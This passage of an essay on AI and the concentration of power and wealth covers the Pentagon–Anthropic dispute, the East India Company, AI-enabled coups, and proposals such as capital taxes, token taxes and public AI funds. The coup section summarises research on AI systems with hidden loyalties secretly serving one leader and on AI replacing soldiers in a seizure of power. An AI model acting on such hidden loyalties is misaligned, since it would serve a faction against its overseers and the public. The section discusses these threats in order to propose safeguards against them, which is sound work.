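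The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, did not think the law lets the government blacklist a contractor for openly enforcing its own terms. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed pro-executive panel rulings in three major cases since 2018.

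The military relied on Claude enough to keep using it in the Iran war after talks with Anthropic had collapsed, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). By November, the Pentagon's technology chief said it no longer used Claude for "war activities". The Pentagon had alternatives, since Google, OpenAI and xAI had received similar contracts in July 2025. Anthropic could afford to lose its contract, which was worth less than 1 percent of its yearly sales.

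A government with only one capable supplier is in a much weaker position. In 2022 Ukraine asked Musk to extend his Starlink satellite service to Crimea for an attack on Russian warships. He refused, and no other company offered a comparable network. Marciniak adds that switching AI models may not free a government from its supplier if the new model runs on that supplier's cloud or chips.

### The East India Company

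The East India Company is the best-known example of a business that took over a state. Queen Elizabeth I chartered it in 1600 with a monopoly on English trade with Asia. It was mainly a trading company until the Mughal empire, which had ruled most of India, fell apart in the 18th century. In 1757 the company's troops under Robert Clive defeated the ruler of Bengal at Plassey, after Clive made a secret deal with one of the ruler's commanders. In 1764 they defeated the Mughal emperor and his allies at Buxar.

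The next year the emperor granted the company the *diwani*, the right to collect taxes in Bengal and two neighboring provinces with roughly 20 million people. The company paid him 2.6 million rupees a year and kept what was left after expenses, which Clive expected to be about £1.65 million. It spent much of the surplus on Indian cloth and other goods to sell in Britain, so Bengal's taxes paid for its own exports. A famine in 1769 and 1770 killed a large part of the population, by some estimates up to a third. The company collected more tax in 1771 than in 1768.

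Taxes also paid for an army, which had about 200,000 men by the early 19th century. Most were Indian soldiers, known as sepoys, under British officers.

The company used money to protect itself in London. A parliamentary inquiry in 1695 found that it had paid large bribes to get its charter renewed, and the House of Commons impeached a senior minister, the Duke of Leeds, for taking one. Many shareholders and former officials later sat in Parliament, and Clive used his Indian fortune to control several seats. In 1783 the Commons passed a bill that would have put the company under commissioners chosen by Parliament. The company campaigned against it. King George III got the House of Lords to reject the bill, then dismissed the government. The company's allies helped William Pitt win the election that followed, and Pitt passed a milder law.

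| Year | What Parliament did |
|---|---|
| 1773 | lent the company £1.4 million, created a governor-general and a supreme court in Calcutta, and let ministers see its political correspondence |
| 1784 | put its civil and military policy under a government board, but left it its trade and most appointments |
| 1813 | ended its monopoly on trade with India |
| 1833 | ended its trading altogether and guaranteed shareholders a 10.5 percent dividend |
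| 1853 | replaced the directors' right to appoint officials with competitive examinations |
| 1858 | transferred its territory and army to the Crown |

Parliament had leverage because the company needed it. The company had to renew its charter about every 20 years, depended on the Royal Navy, and nearly went bankrupt in 1772, when its military costs had outgrown the surplus from Bengal. Even so, company rule lasted 93 years after the tax grant. Parliament ended it only after the sepoys of the Bengal army rebelled in 1857 and British troops and loyal Indian units put the rebellion down. Shareholders went on collecting their dividend until 1874. Indians did not get a say in their government, because the company's powers passed to the British state.

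AI companies are in a different position from the East India Company in 1765, which gained its powers where the existing state was collapsing and its own government was months away by ship. Most AI data centers are in countries with strong governments. A closer parallel would be a weak government that handed its tax collection, courts or policing to a foreign AI company because the company could run them better. Such a government might struggle to take the work back once its own officials had left.

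### Seizing power with fewer helpers

The East India Company's rule depended on soldiers who could refuse to obey, and in 1857 many did. Rulers still depend on soldiers who can refuse. When South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law in December 2024, he sent troops to the National Assembly. One commander later testified that Yoon had told him to drag the lawmakers out and that he had not carried out the order. Within three hours of the declaration, 190 lawmakers had voted to end martial law.

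Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove a check on coups, the need to persuade many people to help. If machines did the work of soldiers and officials, one person or a small group could take over even an established democracy. They think the greatest danger comes from heads of state, military commanders and the leaders of the top AI companies.

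They describe three developments that would raise the risk:

- Institutions might use AI systems that obey one leader rather than the law.
- An AI system might secretly serve someone other than the institution using it.
- A few people might keep the most capable AI to themselves.

Each makes the others more likely. For example, if AI systems did all of a company's research, its chief executive could have them build hidden loyalties into later models without any employee knowing.

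The argument assumes AI that surpasses the best human experts at tasks such as military planning and hacking, along with robots that can fully replace soldiers. Davidson and his co-authors, writing in April 2025, say this is far beyond the AI of that time. *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey et al., 2025) reports that fully autonomous military robots were not yet widely used in combat that year. But a coup would not require a fully automated army. Some past coups have succeeded with a few battalions because the rest of the army did not intervene.

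Davidson and his co-authors propose that AI companies forbid their models to help with a coup, let outsiders audit the models for hidden loyalties, and share their best capabilities with several independent parties. They also propose that governments buy military AI from more than one supplier and make sure no one person commands enough of it to seize power.

The Pentagon dispute shows how hard some of these safeguards would be to apply. Davidson and his co-authors want companies to write limits into their government contracts and build refusals into their models, but the appeals court accepted such refusals as a reason to exclude a supplier. The Pentagon's fear that a supplier might manipulate a model also resembles the co-authors' own warning about hidden loyalties. Buying from several independent companies would reduce the risk of abuse by either side, since neither a general nor a chief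 executive would then control all the systems.

Competition between AI companies makes it harder for any one of them to stage a coup. If several have similar models, the others can help a government detect and resist an attempt. This protection weakens if one company pulls far ahead with models it doesn't release. It also does little to prevent a coup by a head of state, who may be able to give orders to all the companies at once.

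Rival countries are a weaker obstacle. A nuclear-armed neighbor could deter a new dictator from conquering the world, but it would have little reason to defend another country's constitution. Davidson and his co-authors expect rivalry to increase the danger by pushing armies to adopt autonomous weapons before testing them properly.

A coup from inside the government seems more likely than one by an AI company. Human soldiers are the strongest obstacle to seizing power for now, and a company would have no soldiers of its own. Police could arrest its executives, and the government could switch off its data centers. A president or general already has legal authority over an army, and crises give leaders an excuse to demand obedience from machines as well.

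Laws work only if people are willing to enforce them. When President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law in South Korea in December 2024, soldiers held back, lawmakers voted to end it, and the Constitutional Court removed him from office four months later. Davidson et al. acknowledge that a leader trying to seize power could remove many of the safeguards they propose. They expect safeguards that no single person can switch off, such as legislative oversight or limits built into the technology, to last longest.

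## Taxes, shared ownership and other ways to spread the gains

As long as elections decide who governs, voters can tax the owners of AI or make themselves part-owners. Wealth in rich countries became much more equal between about 1914 and 1980. Some of the causes depended on the value of people's work, so they would have little effect in a heavily automated economy, but others could work again.

### The leveling of 1914 to 1980

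| Country | Richest 1%, 1910 | Richest 1%, 1980 | Richest 10%, 1910 | Richest 10%, 1980 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 70% | 23% | 90% | 63% |
| France | 60% | 22% | 90% | 62% |
| Sweden | 60% | 17% | 90% | 53% |
| United States | 45% | 30% | 80% | 67% |

*Approximate shares of all wealth, from Piketty's 2013 book.*

Most of the wealth the rich lost went to the people just below them. Piketty estimates that the poorer half of a country has rarely owned more than a tenth of its wealth.

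Piketty gives most of the credit to the two world wars and the policies that came with them. In France, physical destruction explains only a quarter to a third of the fall in capital relative to national income. It explains much less in Britain, where capital fell by about four years' worth of national income but bombing destroyed less than a tenth of one year's worth. Britons sold foreign assets to pay for the wars and saved little, while rent controls and nationalization pushed down the prices of houses and companies. Inflation ruined people who had lent to governments. French prices rose about a hundredfold between 1914 and 1950, so a fortune kept in French government bonds lost 99 percent of its value.

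The wars also brought higher taxes. The top US income tax rate rose from 7 percent in 1913 to 94 percent in 1944, and was still 91 percent in 1963. Few people paid rates that high, but Piketty thinks heavy taxes on large incomes and estates explain why the old fortunes did not grow back after 1945.

The historian Walter Scheidel goes further in *The Great Leveler* (2017), arguing that only wars that mobilized whole societies, violent revolutions, state collapse and deadly epidemics have ever reduced inequality substantially. In Japan, the richest 1 percent's share of income fell from 19.9 percent in 1938 to 6.4 percent in 1945. The American occupation then brought land reform and a wealth tax with a top rate of 90 percent.

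Sweden is hard for both of them to explain, because it stayed out of both world wars and its wealth still became more equal than Britain's or France's. Scheidel answers that Sweden armed heavily in the Second World War for fear of invasion, and that this helped its government raise taxes. In *Richer and More Equal* (2024), the economist Daniel Waldenström argues instead that the rich lost share mainly because ordinary families' wealth grew faster as they bought homes and built up pensions.

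Schools and unions reduced wage inequality. About 9 percent of young Americans finished high school in 1910, and about half did in 1940. In *The Race between Education and Technology* (2008), Claudia Goldin and Lawrence Katz credit this increase with holding down the wage premium for educated workers. *Unions and Inequality over the Twentieth Century* (2021), by Henry Farber and colleagues, uses opinion polls going back to 1936 to identify union households and finds that unions explain a significant part of the fall in income inequality up to the late 1960s. Historians have not broadly agreed on how much each cause contributed to the fall in inequality, because war, inflation, taxes and unions came at about the same time.

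### Which causes could return

Ordinary families could buy homes because their wages were rising. Schooling and unions also helped people through their wages, so all three would do little for people whose work had lost most of its value.

Inflation would hurt today's largest fortunes less than it hurt French bondholders, because AI founders hold shares, which tend to rise in value with prices in the long run. War could destroy data centers, but in Korinek and Suh's model of a fully automated economy, which grows 18 percent a year, owners who lost half their capital would recover it in about four years.

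Taxes can spread the gains from AI without depending on anyone's wages, but high tax rates on the rich may have depended on wars fought by mass armies. In *Taxing the Rich* (2016), Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage compared 20 countries over two centuries. They found that governments raised top tax rates sharply when they conscripted mass armies, and that neither democracy nor high inequality had the same effect. They argue that when poor families had to give up their sons, voters thought it fair that rich families should give up some of their wealth. A war fought with drones instead of conscripts would not give voters this reason to tax the rich.

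### Taxing capital and inheritances

Trammell and Patel adopt Piketty's remedy, a tax on capital at a rate that rises with the owner's wealth. The rate needed depends on how much faster the largest fortunes grow than the rest. If a group's wealth would otherwise grow 3 percentage points a year faster than everyone else's, a yearly tax of 3 percent on that wealth would hold the group's share of total wealth steady, provided its members kept saving and investing as before. If faster economic growth widened the gap to 9 points, the tax would have to be 9 percent.

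Voters might accept such a tax more readily than they would now. People tend to think income from inherited capital is less deserved than income from work, so a government could take much of it without seeming to threaten personal rights in general.

Advanced AI would make a tax on capital harder to collect. Suppose an investor owns equal amounts of capital in two countries, one of them raises its tax, and she reinvests all her returns in the other. With a return of 5 percent, the low-tax country has twice as much of her capital after about eight years. With a return of 100 percent, that takes about seven months. Equipment that wears out quickly speeds this up, because she can also put the replacements in the low-tax country. A factory run by robots needs no skilled workers nearby, so Trammell and Patel think it could operate in almost any country, or even in international waters or space.

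Other countries can punish a tax haven at little economic cost today because its small population keeps its economy small. Under full automation, a haven that attracted enough capital might outgrow the countries trying to punish it. Trammell and Patel therefore think that establishing a global capital tax may one day be the world's most pressing problem. The closest measure so far is the 15 percent minimum tax on the profits of large multinational companies, which more than 130 countries agreed on in 2021. In June 2025, after the US Congress considered retaliatory taxes, the G7 governments agreed to exempt American companies from its main provisions.

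Inheritance taxes may discourage saving less than other taxes on capital, because roughly half of what people leave behind is money they had meant to spend but did not live long enough to use. Trammell and Patel suggest taxing large inheritances and topping up small ones, perhaps with a payment to every newborn. The United States government now puts $1,000 into an investment account, known as a Trump account, for each child born between 2025 and 2028, but a 2025 law raised the amount a person can leave free of federal estate tax to $15 million. The weakness of inheritance taxes is that they are collected only after someone dies, and trusts, foundations and longer lives can all delay them.

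Owners cannot move land and minerals abroad to escape a tax. But the tax cannot raise more than the income from land and minerals, which is about 5 percent of the world's income. A tax on spending, with the proceeds paid out equally, would not discourage saving. However, it would not stop the ownership of capital, and the power that goes with it, from becoming more concentrated.

Trammell and Patel also suggest extending the minimum spending rule for American foundations to individuals. Very rich people would have to spend a minimum fraction of their wealth or lose the difference. This would prevent them from growing their fortunes indefinitely by saving, but it would also require them to consume more.

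### Who bears a tax on capital

Albrecht argues that workers would end up paying much of a capital tax as long as they still earned wages. He assumes that in the long run, people save only if they receive a certain return after tax. If savers require 5 percent and the government takes a fifth of capital income, machines have to return 6.25 percent before tax. Companies then use fewer machines until the return reaches that level, and with fewer machines each worker produces and earns less.

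| Capital share before the tax | Elasticity of substitution | Change in capital | Change in wages | Change in workers' income if they receive all the revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 1 | −28% | −11% | −2% |
| 70% | 2 | −70% | −32% | −14% |

*Long-run effects of a 20 percent tax on capital income if savers insist on the same return after tax, with technology unchanged and no depreciation.*

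In this model, workers lose even if the government gives them all the revenue it collects, and they lose more in the kind of economy that AI might create. International agreement would not help, because a tax that every country imposed at the same rate would stop investors from moving their money abroad, but investors could still save less.

The result depends on savers demanding a fixed return. Trammell and Patel expect the largest fortunes to end up with people who save most of their income for its own sake and who might save almost as much after a tax. The argument also does not apply to rent, because an owner has no reason to withdraw a scarce asset when the government takes part of the excess return. The US government used this reasoning in the Second World War, when it taxed excess profits at up to 95 percent. A similar tax today would fall mainly on companies such as Nvidia and SK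 hynix. It would be hard to design, because some of what looks like rent is compensation for the risk of a glut.

Under full automation, there would be hardly any wages for a capital tax to reduce. The tax would slow growth instead, and Trammell and Patel concede that it would do so more than a capital tax does today, because saving would be the main source of growth. If the tax cut growth from 18 to 12 percent a year, the economy would still double about every six years.

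Albrecht is therefore partly talking about a different period from Trammell and Patel. While most people live on wages, a broad tax on capital may hurt them, and taxes on rent, land or spending are safer. Once most people have no wages, taxing capital or owning it publicly may be the only way to support them. A government has to change its taxes before the owners of capital become too powerful to tax, but it doesn't know how close the second period is.

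### California's billionaire tax and other votes of 2026

In November 2026 Californians rejected Proposition 40 by 52.8 to 47.2 percent, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *California voters reject Prop. 40 billionaire tax* (2026). The measure would have imposed a one-time tax of 5 percent on the wealth of residents worth more than $1 billion, with most of the money going to health care. Voters also narrowly approved Proposition 42, which bans new state taxes on financial assets, business interests and intellectual property. Only another ballot measure can undo the ban, according to WFTV's *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback*.

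Supporters expected to raise $100 billion. According to CBS News' *California voters reject Prop. 40 billionaire wealth tax*, a Stanford study estimated about $30 billion and found that billionaires who had already left, including Google's founders, had taken $540 billion, or 30 percent of the state's billionaire wealth. Those departures alone would have lowered the yield of a 5 percent tax from about $90 billion to $63 billion, so the researchers must have expected other losses too. Much of the movement that Trammell and Patel fear therefore happened before the vote. To limit such departures, the tax would have applied to billionaires who lived in California on January 1, 2026. But Proposition 42 also forbids retroactive taxes, so any future wealth tax will have to give billionaires time to leave.

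Opponents spent $378 million, including $102 million from Google co-founder Sergey Brin, while supporters raised $33.5 million. The opponents' spending was a little over 1 percent of even the Stanford estimate of the tax, so it paid off if it made defeat only slightly more likely. Money was not the only reason for the defeat. The Democratic governor, Gavin Newsom, opposed the tax, as did the state teachers' association and Planned Parenthood, though the economists Daron Acemoglu and Joseph Stiglitz supported it. The health care union behind the measure says it will try again in 2028 if legislators do not find other funding.

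Higher taxes on income did much better. Washington voters upheld a 9.9 percent tax on household income above $1 million, and Colorado voters adopted a graduated tax that reaches 8.4 percent at the same income. Legislatures in Hawaii, Maine and Rhode Island approved new taxes on such incomes. California extended its higher rates on incomes above $371,000.

These taxes apply to salaries and profits from selling shares, but they mostly miss the fortunes that AI has created. Someone whose shares rise by $10 billion has no taxable income from the gain if they sell none of them. They can borrow against the shares to live comfortably, and under US law the gain escapes income tax if they hold the shares until death.

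### Taxing the use of AI

A government could instead tax each use of AI. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes a surcharge on tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Companies usually bill by the token. At a rate of 10 percent, a company that charged a customer $1 would owe the government 10 cents.

The country where the customer is billed would collect the tax, so a Kenyan user's payments would bring revenue to Kenya even if the chips were in Virginia. A corporate tax cannot easily do this, because companies can move their profits, patents and data centers to low-tax countries. Many governments already collect value-added tax on foreign digital services in a similar way.

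Checking the bills would be difficult. A company could use a cheaper model than the one it bills for, or underreport the tokens a model uses in its hidden reasoning. Irwin and colleagues want cloud providers to check token counts against their own records. Where that fails, the government would charge a standard amount for each type of model, much as Norway taxes oil at a set price to stop companies from understating their earnings. The last resort would be to inspect the model itself. They concede that the first two methods don't work reliably yet. A company that runs an open-weight model on its own computers has no cloud provider to report on it, so they suggest an international register of advanced chips.

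Irwin and colleagues also exempt AI that businesses buy to produce something else, to avoid discouraging investment. A company that replaced its support staff with a chatbot would pay no token tax, even though they present the tax as a way to stop favoring machines over workers. The tax would raise money from AI but do little to slow the replacement of workers.

A tax on AI sales would raise a modest amount for now. At October's rate of sales, a 10 percent tax worldwide, with no exemptions, would raise about $35 billion a year, less than 1 percent of what the US federal government collects. Customers would probably pay part of the tax through higher prices, and people who can barely afford AI might stop using it.

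The countries with the most to gain may not be able to keep the tax. The United States threatened tariffs against countries that taxed the revenue of American internet companies, and Canada dropped its tax in June 2025, a few days after Trump broke off trade talks over it. Irwin and colleagues hope a group of countries, perhaps led by the European Union, would be harder to intimidate.

### The oil funds of Alaska and Norway

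Public ownership would give people a share of AI profits without the government having to tax those profits every year. The two best-known examples began with oil. In 1976 Alaskans amended their constitution to put at least a quarter of the state's mineral royalties into a permanent fund. Norway passed a law in 1990 to save its oil income, and made the first deposit in 1996.

| | Alaska | Norway | Sanders's proposed AI fund |
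|---|---|---|---|
| Value | over $80 billion | $2.3 trillion | $7 trillion |
| Value per resident | about $110,000 | about $410,000 | about $20,000 |
| Yearly withdrawal | about 5% | about 3% | 5% |
| Who receives it | residents and the state budget | the national budget | residents |

*Alaska's value is for 2025. The value for Norway comes from Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders pushes for 50% public ownership of American AI companies*.*

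Alaska has paid nearly every resident a dividend from a state fund since 1982, usually between $1,000 and $2,000 a year. In a 2022 study, Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu compared Alaska with similar states and found that the payments did not reduce overall employment, though more people worked part time. The payments are less secure than the fund itself. After oil prices fell, the governor cut the 2016 dividend by about half, and legislators have since argued every year over how to divide the money between residents and the state's budget.

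Norway's sovereign wealth fund pays no dividend to individuals. The government spends roughly the fund's expected return after inflation, about 3 percent of its value a year, and leaves the rest for later generations. The fund invests only abroad and may own no more than 10 percent of a listed company. These rules keep politicians from using it to run Norwegian businesses, but they also give Norwegians little say over the companies they partly own.

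Both governments owned the oil or had the legal right to tax it heavily before the profits arrived. AI companies belong to private investors, so a government that wanted a similar fund would have to buy shares, accept them as gifts or take them.

### A public fund of AI shares

In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill that would impose a one-time tax of 50 percent on the stock of the largest American AI companies, payable in shares (Sanders's Senate office, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*). It would apply to companies with at least $200 million in yearly AI sales. Companies such as Google would have to separate their AI business from the rest, and the public would receive half of the AI part. The text of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, from the same office, also taxes shares that a company issues later, including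 those it gives to employees, which would make raising money more expensive.

Sanders argues that the public has a claim on AI because companies built it from everyone's writing, art and research. His argument resembles the wartime one that those who profit from other people's sacrifice owe them something.

A commission of seven, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would vote the shares to block decisions that hurt Americans, according to Associated Press' *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership of AI* (2026). It might not have enough votes in some companies, such as Anthropic, where the founders could still outvote it. Where the commission had control, a president who filled it with loyalists could direct several leading labs at once, which would increase the risk of a coup from inside the government. Norway's 10 percent limit avoids this risk.

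For a smaller fund that owned 10 percent of the listed AI companies, the payment per person is easy to estimate. Sanders's figure of $7 trillion for half the shares implies that the companies were worth about $14 trillion in June. That includes OpenAI, which is still private and which OpenAI (2026) valued at $852 billion in March. Anthropic has since become a listed company, and its value rose from $965 billion to roughly $1.75 trillion at the close of its first day of trading. The two changes nearly cancel out, so $14 trillion is a reasonable estimate for the listed companies if the others' values have not changed much. (SpaceX's shares, for one, have fallen.)

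A tenth of $14 trillion is $1.4 trillion. A fund that paid out 5 percent of its value each year would distribute $70 billion, or about $204 for each of 343 million Americans.

| Yearly payout | Fund owns 10% | Fund owns 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $41 | $204 |
| 3% | $122 | $612 |
| 5% | $204 | $1,020 |

*Annual payment per American if the companies are worth $14 trillion.*

A fund that owned 10 percent of the companies could pay each person $1,000 a year, as Alaska's does in a poor year, only if the companies were worth almost $70 trillion, about twice the annual output of the United States. They might well be worth that much if machines did most of the work. The payment would then replace very little of an ordinary wage, but a fund that reinvested its profits would have grown along with the companies.

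The 5 percent annual payout is also an assumption. Many AI companies lose money or reinvest what they earn, so the fund would have to sell shares to pay it. Sanders's office says that companies, not the government, would bear any loss if AI shares fell. The government would lose no money it had spent, but Americans who had come to rely on the payments would receive less.

TAG24's *Bernie Sanders calls for 50% public stake in AI giants* gives Sanders's bill virtually no chance of passing. Smaller public stakes have wider support. Trump has mused about a government share in AI companies, and in August 2025 his administration took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel. White House officials disagree about whether to put any AI shares into a national fund or into children's Trump accounts. In April 2026, OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake. Such offers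 cost a company less than a tax it could not negotiate, and may make that tax less likely.

### Promises by the companies

Companies could also agree to share extreme profits before they know who will earn them. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute proposed such a contract in *The Windfall Clause* (2020). A signatory would owe the public a share of its profits only if those profits became enormous relative to the world economy. Under their illustrative schedule, it would owe nothing on profits below 0.1 percent of world output, 1 percent on the part between 0.1 and 1 percent, 20 percent on the part between 1 and 10 percent, and 50 percent on anything higher.

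World output is now about $120 trillion, so payments would begin at a profit of $120 billion a year. At the pace of its latest quarter, Nvidia would make about $261 billion in profit a year and owe 1 percent of the $141 billion above that threshold, or $1.4 billion. O'Keefe and colleagues thought companies might agree to the clause because signing it costs them almost nothing at the time. But payments depend on profit, not power. In Goldstein and Salib's imagined 2045, the threshold would be $672 billion, so their four powerful but barely profitable AI companies would owe nothing.

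No leading AI company has publicly signed the clause, and the institute closed in 2024. In 2019, OpenAI adopted a related rule that limited its first investors' returns to 100 times their investment and reserved the rest for its nonprofit parent. It dropped the limit when it reorganized in October 2025, and the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 percent of the company instead. The foundation also kept control of the company, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026).

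The OpenAI Foundation held shares and rights to shares worth $167 billion at the end of 2025, making it the largest US charity by assets, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). These holdings are probably worth much more now. The Rio Times' *OpenAI Reportedly Raises US$11 Billion* (2026) values OpenAI at $1.25 trillion in November. If this year's investments diluted every owner equally, the Foundation would own about 22 percent, worth about $280 billion, in addition to its rights to further shares.

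The OpenAI Foundation has given away little so far. It made about $41 million in grants in 2025, although it had only $14 million in cash when the year began. OpenAI announced in *Built to benefit everyone* that the Foundation would start with a $25 billion commitment to health and to reducing the risks of AI. The 5 percent spending minimum for private foundations does not apply to the Foundation because it is a public charity. If the minimum applied, the Foundation would have to spend more than $8 billion a year at the 2025 valuation.

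Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund starts with 5 percent of the company's shares, and the board may add another 2 percent of the shares for every 50 percent rise in the company's value above a baseline, according to Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026). The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’* reports that the fund, the founders' pledge and a program that matches employees' gifts would together put about 20 percent of the shares toward public purposes. The fund is a company that Anthropic owns entirely. Musk suggested that Anthropic give the shares directly to the public.

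These commitments are larger than anything a government has yet taken from AI companies, but the recipients have no right to the money and no vote on how the donors spend it.

### Bargaining over data and skills

Workers can ask for a share of the gains while companies still need their knowledge. Hollywood's writers went on strike for 148 days in 2023 and won a contract that bars studios from using AI to write or rewrite scripts and from requiring writers to use it. American dockworkers on the East and Gulf coasts went further, winning a 62 percent raise over six years and a ban on fully automated port equipment after a three-day strike in 2024. Both groups could stop an industry by refusing to work. But only about 6 percent of private-sector workers in the United States now belong to a union, compared with roughly a third in the 1950s.

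Data might give other workers something to bargain with. In *Should We Treat Data as Labor?* (2018), Imanol Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues propose that people organize to sell the data that AI systems learn from. The customer support assistant that Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied learned from the most skilled agents' conversations and passed their methods on to beginners. The skilled agents became hardly any faster, and the company did not pay them for what the assistant had learned from them.

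Authors have had more success in court. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion for downloading pirated copies of roughly 500,000 books, or about $3,000 per book. The judge had already ruled that training a model on lawfully bought books was fair use, so the settlement established no right to be paid for training.

Such bargaining power may not last long. Workers who stop working cannot take back what a model has already learned from them, and a company that cannot agree with one group of experts can often hire others. Labs also increasingly rely on problems that a computer can check, which need fewer human examples. Workers would therefore do better to ask for shares or a lasting royalty than for a single payment, and to ask before they hand over the data.
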